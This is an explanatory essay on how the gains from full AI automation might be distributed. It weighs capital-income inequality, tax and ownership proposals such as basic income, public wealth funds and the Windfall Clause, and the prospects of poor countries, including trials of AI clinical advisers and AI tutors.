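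Returns would fall more slowly for robots that need no carpenter. If 100 robots earn $10 a year each, 200 might earn $9 each, raising the owners' income from $1,000 to $1,800. Capital and labour would then be substitutes, meaning that adding capital raises the owners' share of total income. The owners could reinvest in more robots without lowering their returns much.

The evidence that capital and labour have been complements is strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital has not easily replaced labour in the United States. They also note that capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of modern history, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. That share recently reached 44% in American business outside farming. This could be an early sign of change, but Imas warns that changes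 in accounting may explain some or all of the rise.

The same reasoning implies that AI could raise labour's share of income if people remained essential for producing some important goods. Robots would then be like extra hammers, and the people doing the remaining tasks would be like the carpenters. Trammell and Patel's prediction about inequality therefore depends on full automation.

### Who owns the machines now

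If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble that of wealth, which is much more unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%.

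The figure for shares is probably the best guide, because about half the wealth of poorer Americans is property, mostly their own homes, which aren't used in automated production. If land became as scarce as Barnett expects, homeowners would do better, but land is usually a small part of a house's value. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

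If American output grew a hundredfold and all of it went to shareholders in proportion to their current holdings, the poorer half of adults would receive an average of about $237,000 a year each. But 42% of Americans own no shares and would receive nothing. Whether the poorest owned any shares would therefore matter more to them than the gap between millionaires and billionaires.

Small investors may also struggle to earn the same returns as large ones. Private companies, whose shares ordinary people usually can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Many AI companies gained most of their value while private. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, but they acknowledge that AI could reverse it by making it cheaper to pool small savings or value private companies.

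### Two heirs and a household with nothing

Differences in saving have large effects when returns are high. Suppose two heirs each inherit $100,000 and earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return, so her fortune grows by 18% a year and reaches about $390 million after 50 years. The other reinvests half, so his grows by 10% a year and reaches about $12 million. Her fortune is then about 33 times as large as his.

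The gap in their spending is smaller. The first heir spends a tenth of her return each year, and the second spends half of his. In the fiftieth year, she spends about $7.9 million and he spends about $1.2 million, a ratio of less than seven to one. For the first 22 years, he spends more than she does.

If a household owns nothing, its wealth after 50 years is still zero, whether the rate of return is 20%, 200% or anything else. If its wages have also fallen close to zero, it depends entirely on transfers, however much the economy grows.

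If a household saved $1,000 a year and reinvested everything it earned at 20%, it would have about $45 million after 50 years. In an economy where extra capital doesn't drive down returns, everyone could do this at once. But a household without wages would need to receive considerably more than $1,000 a year to save that much, because it would also have to buy food. And it would need access to investments that pay 20%.

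### Would the order of wealth freeze?

The writer Rudolf Laine expects the order from richest to poorest to become nearly permanent. As Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates his argument, if AI does all work, including starting and running companies, nobody can rise through talent or hard work. If everyone also has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return on their wealth. Someone a thousand times richer than their neighbour when this begins would still be a thousand times richer a century later.

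Laine concludes that wealth gaps would stay constant, assuming that people earn equal returns and save at similar rates. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen because the rich would save more and have better investments to choose from. They also expect new founders to stop displacing old fortunes, because the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that investors own. In both accounts, people who start with nothing stay at the bottom.

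In the same post, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt. One is that families divide their fortunes. If a billionaire has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But division matters much less when returns are as high as the first heir's 18% a year. At that rate, a fortune grows 143-fold in 30 years, so each of four children would still inherit 36 times what their parent started with.

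Another reason is that people could save part of a public payment, as the household above could. Alexander imagines a first year after the arrival of advanced AI in which investments grow a thousandfold. Someone who received $50,000 and invested half would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything would have only the next payment. New inequalities would then arise among people who had started with the same amount, and the existing distribution of wealth would not stay fixed. This answers the claim that nobody could rise, but only if someone makes the payment. Alexander also thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the largest fortunes, since they may be less tolerant of billionaires who no longer do anything the economy needs.

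### Would ownership matter if everything were cheap?

Thompson argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have every material thing they want, and he asks why anyone would then need to own robots. But low prices don't help people who have no income. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* against the investor Garry Tan, who trusts open markets more than redistribution. Mowshowitz argues that even if prices fell and quality rose, people without enough capital would starve.

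Mowshowitz doesn't share Trammell and Patel's concern about inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies, and he thinks a very small tax could support everyone. His objection is convincing about what the economy could afford, since a small tax could pay for a $100,000 floor after hundredfold growth. But it doesn't settle whether anyone would collect the tax, and Trammell and Patel are warning about what happens if nobody does.

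The economist Tom Holden, whom Mowshowitz also discusses, objects that people's living standards depend on what they consume rather than what they own. The two heirs illustrate his point, since one had 33 times the other's wealth but spent less than seven times as much. Trammell and Patel accept that a consumption tax could limit after-tax income inequality, but they also want to spread ownership because they think wealth brings power. Holden's distinction doesn't help the household that has neither wealth nor anything to spend.

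The most fundamental objection is to Trammell and Patel's assumption that people still own the machines and the law still protects property. Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Mowshowitz adds that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly all the capital. Trammell and Patel set these possibilities aside and consider what would follow if ownership survived, so the objections don't refute their reasoning, but they do make their forecast less likely to come true. These possibilities should not reassure the poorest, because anyone able to cancel a billionaire's claim to a robot factory could also cancel a pension.

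## Which ways of sharing the gains have been proposed, and how would they work?

A household with no assets and no wages can share in a richer economy only if someone gives it money, property or services. A government could pay for this by taxing the people who own the machines or by becoming an owner itself. Companies could also promise to give away part of their future profits. Nearly all the proposals cover a single country, usually the United States.

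| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Every adult or resident, in cash | When a law takes effect |
| Universal basic services | Taxpayers | Everyone, as free housing, food, care and so on | When the government can supply them |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever fills the fund, such as taxpayers or AI companies | Citizens, through dividends or public spending | When the fund earns a return |
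| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers or companies | Each person, as shares or other assets | When the assets pay dividends or the holder may sell them |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that have signed it | Whoever the agreement names | When a company's profits become enormous |

### What a basic income would cost

A basic income covers people with no job and no assets because it requires neither. Narrower schemes can miss them. Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, suggests an income floor for workers whom AI displaces, but a school-leaver who never found a first job might not qualify. People also have to claim such payments, and Chao notes that only 26% of Americans who were unemployed in 2022 had applied for unemployment insurance since leaving their last job.

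According to *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025), paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of GDP. Each adult would receive 12% of the affluent benchmark. If total payments stayed at 11% of GDP, output per adult would have to grow more than eightfold for each adult's payment to reach the benchmark.

Nayebi calculates how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for this without new taxes or new jobs. The threshold is

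γ = [b / (Θ · (1 − c) · α^(1−ρ) · (A·k)^ρ)]^σ

Here γ is AI's productivity compared with earlier automation, b is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP, Θ is the fraction of AI's income that the government takes, and c is the fraction that goes on running costs. Dividing b by Θ · (1 − c) gives the share of national income that AI has to earn. The rest of the formula converts this share into a productivity level, using the share of tasks that machines do (α, set at 42%), general technology (A), the capital stock relative to output (k) and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ, set at 0.66, which makes ρ about −0.52).

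Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, roughly the share of profits that American companies now pay in federal tax, and c at 50% to 60%. With these values, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. It would reach that level around 2031 if its productivity doubled every two years, or around 2052 if it doubled every ten.

These inputs can't produce that result in a real economy. If half of AI's income goes on running costs and the government takes 14.5% of the rest, the government gets 7.25% of what AI earns. Payments worth 11% of GDP would therefore require AI to earn 152% of GDP. By the same formula, AI would earn all national income at about 3.7 times existing productivity, so a threshold of five or six times is impossible.

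A higher tax rate could fund the basic income. If the government took a third of AI's earnings, AI would have to earn 66% to 83% of GDP, and the threshold would fall to about three times existing productivity. Even if all national income went to AI, the government would need to take 22% to 28% of it. Nayebi's model is therefore stronger evidence for the need for new taxes than against it.

Nayebi also finds that the payments become affordable sooner if a few companies dominate AI, because they make larger profits for the government to tax. Competition would lower prices, which would reduce those profits but also let people buy more with their basic income.

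### Which taxes could pay for it

Taxes on wages supply much of today's government revenue, so a basic income in a world without wages would need a different source of funding. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) compared several sources. Their model divides the world into 17 regions and speeds up automation tenfold, which raises capital's share of American income from about 34% to 60% by 2060. They then added a basic income of $5,000 a year for Americans.

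The payment clearly helped the lowest-earning 76% of Americans when a progressive income tax, a consumption tax or a general rise in personal taxes funded it. Funding it in these ways lowered American output in 2050 by only 2% to 3%. Low earners did best under the income tax because they paid part of the consumption tax themselves. But when the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund the payment, companies moved abroad and every group of Americans was worse off.

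In this simulation, workers still receive 40% of American income in 2060, so an income tax can raise money from wages. Under full automation, the tax would fall almost entirely on capital and could have some of the same problems as the corporate tax.

A consumption tax has two advantages in such an economy. It doesn't discourage investment, and its revenue depends on where people spend money rather than where they keep their machines. Suppose the tax takes 20% of everything people spend. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today. If they invest the money for a year at a 20% return, they will have $120 and can buy $96 worth. Waiting gets them 20% more goods, as it would without the tax. If the government instead took half of all investment returns, the same person would have $110 after a year, and waiting would get them only 10% more.

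Trammell and Patel therefore consider a flat consumption tax efficient in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, if the government pays out the revenue equally. People with nothing would receive the full payment. If American output grew tenfold and people consumed half of it, a tax of about 31% of spending would leave every American with at least $100,000 a year after paying the tax on their own purchases.

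The same tax would not stop wealth from concentrating. Of the two heirs in the earlier example, the thrifty one spends about 2% of her fortune each year and the other about 10% of his. A 20% tax on spending therefore takes about 0.4% of her wealth each year and 2% of his. Her fortune would keep growing faster than his, and people who saved like her would eventually own nearly all the wealth.

Trammell and Patel therefore favour a progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. A progressive tax on consumption would have much the same effect, but rich people might put off spending until a government cut the rate.

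In a fully automated economy, a capital tax would permanently slow growth, because growth would come from building more machines and the tax would reduce the saving that pays for them. An economy that grew by 25% a year instead of 30% would be 87 times larger after 20 years rather than 190 times. Someone who cares only about the income of the poorest therefore has good reason to prefer the consumption tax, though someone who fears the power of a few owners may prefer the capital tax despite the slower growth.

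#### Capital that moves away

Investors can also shift capital out of a high-tax country without moving their existing machines. Suppose an investor has $1 million of machines in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. From then on, she reinvests all her returns in the other country. At a 5% return, it takes more than eight years before she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a 100% return, she has $2 million to invest in the first year, so by the end of it she has $3 million of machines in the low-tax country and still has $1 million in the high-tax one.

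The high-tax country could keep taxing the machines that stayed, but perhaps not for long. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year. Full automation would also remove one of the main reasons for factories to stay, which is the need for skilled workers nearby. A robot factory could even operate in international waters or in space.

Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a common tax. More than 140 countries have committed to a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from its main rules. Most of the leading AI companies are American. Trammell and Patel expect agreement to become even harder, since a country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it outgrew the others and no longer feared their sanctions. They hope AI might help governments monitor one another and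 keep their promises, but call this hope tenuous.

#### Inheritances, land and computing

Taxing large inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving than taxing the living. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest using the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. This would help children whose parents own nothing, but an unemployed 50-year-old would get nothing unless the scheme covered adults too. The revenue would also arrive slowly, because the tax is collected only when owners die, and AI might help them live much longer.

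A tax on land can't drive it abroad or reduce how much of it there is. But the tax can't raise more than the land's rent, because nobody would want to own land taxed above that. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. The share is higher if urban land is included, because people pay to live near one another.

If the share is the same in the United States, taxing all of that income would raise about $1.6 trillion this year, or $4,700 for each American. The payment would reach $100,000 once output had grown about 21-fold. Trammell and Patel are right that a land tax can't contain inequality when the other 95% of income goes to the owners of machines. But if growth were fast enough, the tax could fund a high minimum income without driving capital abroad.

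A tax on computing would be easier to collect than most taxes, because large AI systems run in a limited number of data centres. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites a projection of nearly $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States this year. A 10% levy on all of it would raise about $60 billion, or about $175 a person. A much higher levy would encourage companies to build data centres abroad and serve Americans over the internet. The robot and chip permits in *AI 2040* could raise much more because the United States and China jointly limit the number of machines.

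OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "early and exploratory", takes a broader approach. According to The Decoder, it recommends higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on companies' "sustained AI-driven returns" and on automated labour. Automated labour would be hard to define, because spreadsheets also do work that clerks used to do, and few people would want to tax them as workers.

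### Owning the machines instead of taxing them

A government that owned part of a company would have less reason to worry about the company moving abroad. If a robot maker that pays $2 billion a year in American tax moved its factories overseas, the government could lose all of that revenue. But a public fund that owned a fifth of the company's shares would still receive a fifth of the dividends.

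*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an Epoch AI article, ranks the proposals by how much control over capital they give people. Basic income recipients can influence the machines only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund adds a shareholder's votes, but the government casts them. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves and can receive dividends without relying on the government to pass them on.

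At the far end of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can stop production by striking. They acknowledge that putting such switches in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky, and use the idea mainly to show how much control citizens could have.

People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that governments need to give them any. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why they might need to. People may save too little or invest badly. A large fund can get better returns than a small saver, especially from private companies. And if most people spent all their cash, a few owners could end up controlling nearly every machine, which would endanger everyone else.

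People with no other income would find it hardest to save, because they have to buy food and pay rent first. They also have the most to lose if the government stops paying. But shares alone might not support them, because fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits and pay no dividend. Someone who isn't allowed to sell could own valuable shares and still be unable to buy food. The poorest would therefore need regular cash from the start, whoever owned the capital.

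### Public wealth funds

Alaska and Norway have both invested oil revenue in shares, but they use the income differently. Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which is worth more than $80 billion. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly all residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The state spends most of the money it draws from the fund on public services.

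Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, or around $11,000 a person. This money goes into the national budget, so, as Trammell and Ho point out, the result is closer to universal basic services than to a universal basic income.

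An Alaskan with no job or savings gets a cheque worth 1% of the affluent benchmark. A Norwegian in the same position gets no cheque but can use public services that Norway's fund helps pay for. Alaska and Norway show that a government can own a large fund for decades and spread the benefits widely.

The Alaska and Norway funds are weaker precedents for filling a fund from AI. Alaska and Norway owned most of their oil to begin with, and the oil companies couldn't take it elsewhere, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) objects to an AI wealth fund partly because technology companies differ so much from the industries behind these older funds.

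OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that could invest in both AI companies and the many other companies that use AI, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Every citizen would have a stake, including people with no assets and no job. The proposal leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from.

OpenAI has since proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values the company at $850 billion, so the larger donation would be worth about $42 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $6.

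Altman has suggested a much larger scheme, which Gardels describes as an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of companies above a certain size, paid in shares. Companies wouldn't need cash to pay it, but each payment would shrink other shareholders' stakes. A fund that kept all the shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 27.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports. The fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or roughly $1,000 a person, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). A seven-person commission would run the fund, and the government would gain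 votes and seats on company boards.

The first payment would be about the same as Alaska's. Sanders's fund would have to become a hundred times more valuable before its dividend alone reached the affluent benchmark, so it would make the poorest Americans rich only if AI companies' profits grew enormously. Norway's fund would do well if any large part of the world economy prospered, but Sanders's would depend on a handful of companies. If competition passed most of the gains from AI on to customers, his fund might own half of an industry that made little profit.

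The transfer could also discourage investment, because investors who had lost half their shares would have good reason to doubt a government's promise never to do it again. If they believed the promise, the tax in theory wouldn't affect their decisions, since it would fall only on investments already made. IANS reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, has warned that companies or shareholders could also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

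### Capital for each person

Universal basic capital can mean giving people assets or helping them to save, and the difference is crucial to anyone with no income. Benzell and Ye simulated a savings scheme in which the American government gives $500 a year until 2030 to everyone aged 21 to 35, except the top 4% of earners. The government also uses taxes to discourage recipients from spending, and each young adult saves about $50,000 more as a result.

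In the simulation, low-skilled Americans born between 1980 and 2009 gain, but the taxes and transfers make American output 0.5% lower by 2050 and 5% lower by 2100. Extra saving doesn't raise American growth much because investors can put the money anywhere in the world. Benzell and Ye also count making young people save more than they would like as a harm. That part of the result matters less to readers who think young people are too impatient.

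The scheme is a poor model for full automation because nearly all the $50,000 comes out of young people's own earnings. Someone without a job would have almost nothing to save except the $500. The government would have to give that person assets directly and probably limit how quickly they could be sold. Trammell and Patel consider a legal maximum on spending because, if capital were the only source of income, a person who sold their shares to pay off a debt could leave themselves and their descendants with nothing.

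### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding agreement to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. Companies could do this without waiting for a government to act. Few expect to earn that much, so signing costs them little today, and they have less reason to resist now than they would after earning the money.

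The proposal's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts here are based on this year's world output at market exchange rates.

| Part of a company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
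| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

The most profitable technology companies earn around $126 billion a year, and at these rates they would owe almost nothing. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $159 billion, or $19 for each person in the world. In a world a hundred times richer, paying everyone $100,000 would take 3.7% of output. One company would owe that much if its profits were about 14% of world output. If five companies split those profits equally, they would owe only half as much in total, because less of the profit would fall in the top bracket.

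The clause could thus support a high floor mainly if one company became extraordinarily dominant. The proposal leaves the choice of recipients open, so people with no job and no assets would benefit only if the company had agreed to pay them. A company might also avoid paying by moving its profits into a business that hadn't signed.

No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement: from 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would have gone to the non-profit that controlled it. The company dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares might be worth more than the old promise, but the episode shows that a company can renegotiate a commitment about future profits before it has to pay anything.

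### What governments and companies have adopted

By late 2026, no large country paid all its adults a basic income they could live on, and none had a public fund that owned a substantial share of the leading AI companies. Sanders's fund was still a proposal when Cameron wrote about it in October. President Trump has discussed public stakes in AI companies with the industry, but according to IANS, nobody had released details of the talks as of July. Stan notes that the American government already holds shares in Intel and IBM but has no legal mechanism for giving the public a stake in AI companies. The government's Intel shares don't by themselves give citizens any income, because it has no duty to pay out the returns.

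The closest the United States has come to universal basic capital is a programme for children, which Congress passed in 2025 without particular reference to AI. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that hold American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18.

These accounts reach children whose parents have no job and no savings, but adults who own nothing get no deposit. If shares grew by 7% a year, each deposit would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. If shares rose a hundredfold, it would be worth $100,000, or one year's income at the affluent benchmark.

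## Would the gains reach people in poor countries?

Most of the world's poorest people live in countries where no leading AI company is based, so their governments would have little AI income to tax. These people might still become richer if their own economies grew, or if machines made medicine and schooling almost free. Otherwise, they would depend on money from abroad.

### How poor countries have caught up

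Trammell and Patel point out that for about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They could do this because other people had already invented the technology they needed. A tailor who sews by hand might make one shirt a day, while a tailor with an electric machine makes ten. In a rich country, tailors already have the machines, so they make more shirts only when somebody invents a better machine. In a poor country, output per tailor can rise tenfold as soon as a factory owner imports the machines and trains people to use them. Low wages give the owner a reason to build the factory there.

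This process did much to reduce extreme poverty. The share of people living below the older line of $2.15 a day fell from 41% in 1981 to 8% in 2024, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026). This decline is some of the best evidence that technology invented in rich countries can eventually help the poorest. But most of the decline came from people selling their work, and advanced AI could make that work much less valuable.

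### When cheap labour stops mattering

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could stop poor countries from catching up, or even push them further behind. A sewing robot costs about as much in Ohio as in Bangladesh, so a company that uses robots gains nothing from Bangladesh's low wages. It might prefer Ohio, which is closer to American customers.

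Their model shows how a country could become poorer while the world becomes richer. World output is

Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

In the model, the poor country owns no capital and earns its income by exporting goods that take a lot of labour to make, such as shirts. A new machine then takes over some of the workers' tasks, which raises capital's share of income from, say, 0.4 to 0.5. If the world has two units of capital for each unit of labour (in the model's units), output rises by 7%, but labour's total earnings fall by 11%, and so does the poor country's income. If the world has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, output rises by 26% and labour's earnings by 5%, because the machine relieves a serious shortage of workers. The poor country could keep the machine out, but it couldn't make foreigners keep paying the old price for its shirts.

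The loss may be temporary. Higher returns on capital encourage people to build more of it, which makes labour valuable again. If production needs only capital and labour, workers normally end up better off. If it also needs land or minerals, the owners of those resources may take all the gain. Korinek and Stiglitz find that this happens when machines can replace workers completely.

Trammell and Patel extend the argument to full automation. They expect that if wages no longer matter, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital its people owned at the start. Suppose people in a rich country have $200,000 of capital each and earn $50,000 in wages, while people in a poor country have $2,000 of capital and earn $2,500. With a 10% return on capital, average incomes are $70,000 and $2,700, a ratio of 26 to one. Without wages, average incomes would be $20,000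 and $200, a ratio of 100 to one.

The poor country could still become richer than it is now. If capital in both countries grew fiftyfold and the return stayed the same, average income would be $1 million in the rich country and $10,000 in the poor one. That $10,000 would be nearly four times the old average but only a tenth of the affluent benchmark. The poor country's capital would have to grow 500-fold for its average income to reach the benchmark, and anyone who owned no capital would still have nothing.

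Foreign investors could build robot factories in a poor country, but they would own the profits. Since the robots would earn no wages, the country would gain only the tax and rent it could charge. Countries with valuable natural resources could charge more. For example, American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would help most poor countries much, because owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in the developing world, including about half of South Africa's.

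In a world a hundred times richer, though, 5% of income would be more than the 3.7% needed to pay everyone $100,000 a year. Resource income could therefore greatly help the countries that have it, even if they never caught up with the owners of machines. A poor country without oil or minerals would get none of it.

### What international institutions expect

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, by Alonso, Berg and colleagues at the IMF (2020), models a rich and a poor country that differ only in productivity. It assumes that robots can closely replace workers. Wages are higher in the rich country, so robots save more money there, and investors move capital out of the poor country to pay for them. In the model, the poor country's output falls during the transition, and it may never recover if robots replace only unskilled workers.

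According to more recent IMF work, poor countries will probably gain from AI, but less than rich ones. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a December 2025 workshop where about 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts discussed two scenarios for the next five years. The participants expected growth to rise almost everywhere. They also thought robots would bring some manufacturing back to rich countries and fewer migrants would find work there, so migrants would send less money home. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, find that the gap in growth would probably persist even if poor countries prepared better and had better access to data and technology.

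The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares the danger to the nineteenth century. It reports that there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800 and that the Industrial Revolution then widened it.

This work is weak evidence about how wide the gap between rich and poor countries would become, because the workshop collected opinions and the models leave out most of the differences between countries. It gives better reason to doubt that the gap would close by itself, since demand for cheap labour was the main force that used to close it.

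### An adviser for four cents

While people still have work to do, AI could help poor countries catch up faster. Know-how is often harder to import than machines because training a doctor or an engineer takes years. An AI adviser could supply some of that know-how over the internet. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

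The first large study of such an adviser was encouraging. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a program that warns clinicians in Nairobi about possible mistakes. Penda Health, the company that owns the clinics, ran the study with OpenAI. Over about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

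Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether the AI adviser helped more patients at Penda's clinics recover. They randomly assigned it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the adviser and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the adviser, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

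The officers with AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only a fifth of the warnings.

This trial is good evidence against a large benefit from AI in these clinics, but only weak evidence against a small one. Treatment rarely failed even without AI, which left little room for improvement. According to the medical news service Epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in this setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

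A study in Nigeria found problems with the advice itself. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) followed 660 visits to two clinics in the city of Kano. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading comments from an AI model. A doctor then examined the same patient and later judged both versions of the plan. For the main comparison, the doctors didn't know which version was written with AI help.

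The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's plan as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

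Part of the difficulty was that the AI knew only what the health worker had written down. Its advice improved slightly when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded. Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier to assist a person, so they can't show what a much better model could do if it questioned patients itself. They do show that AI advice can cost almost nothing, at four cents a patient in Kenya, without making people noticeably healthier.

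### Eight weeks of mathematics

AI tutors have done better. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial by Google and its partner Fab AI with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in the AI classes were supposed to use Google's tutor in half their lessons, or about 12 hours. Scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the comparison group.

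Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. The figure is so large partly because pupils in poor countries usually learn little in a year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a World Bank estimate that literacy improves by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations per school year. Dividing the gain of 0.258 standard deviations by those figures gives Google's range. The same gain would equal far fewer years of learning in a country where schools taught more.

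The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* found a similar effect in Nigeria, with a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations after six weeks. That is larger than the effects of 80% of the education programmes in a database of trials from developing countries. The test included questions about computers and AI, and the gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations.

The effect was much smaller in the United States. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, where an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The comparison is rough because the trials used different tutors and tests, but it fits the idea that a tutor helps most where good teaching is scarce. If that is right, AI teaching could narrow the gap in education between countries. Whether it also narrowed the gap in income would depend on whether employers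 still wanted educated people.

### Vaccines, phones and fertiliser

Some inventions have reached poor people quickly. Vaccination eradicated smallpox by 1980, including in countries that could never have developed the vaccine. Most adults in sub-Saharan Africa now have a mobile phone, though few ever had a landline. Phones spread because they became cheap enough for poor people to buy and because a company could serve a whole district by putting up a mast. AI advice could spread the same way, since it runs on phones people already have.

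Physical goods are harder to provide than advice. A farmer in Malawi could photograph a diseased maize plant and learn from an AI which pesticide to use, but she would still need money to buy it. Robots might eventually make pesticide, fertiliser and medicine very cheap. Until then, someone has to pay for them. Foreign donors have often paid for vaccines and malaria treatment.

Donors are now paying less. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that their direct aid for health will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, and their aid for malaria control by as much as 60%. Malawi, which gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, would lose about half of its direct health aid. AI might discover a better malaria drug during these years, but even a cheap drug can fail to reach people if nobody pays to deliver it.

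### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

If poor countries can't earn enough of the gains, richer people could give them a share. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz are right that a vast economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. But a tiny fraction of today's output could already end extreme poverty, so how much people give now is partial evidence of whether they would share enough later.

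If a government knew every household's income and topped up each poor one exactly to the poverty line of $2.15 a person per day, ending extreme poverty would cost only 0.08% of world output. Nobody has this information, because household surveys typically cover at most one person in 10,000. An official might know only that two families have mud floors. If one lives on $1.50 a person per day and the other on $2.50, the official has to give both 65 cents a person per day to be sure of bringing the poorer one up to the line.

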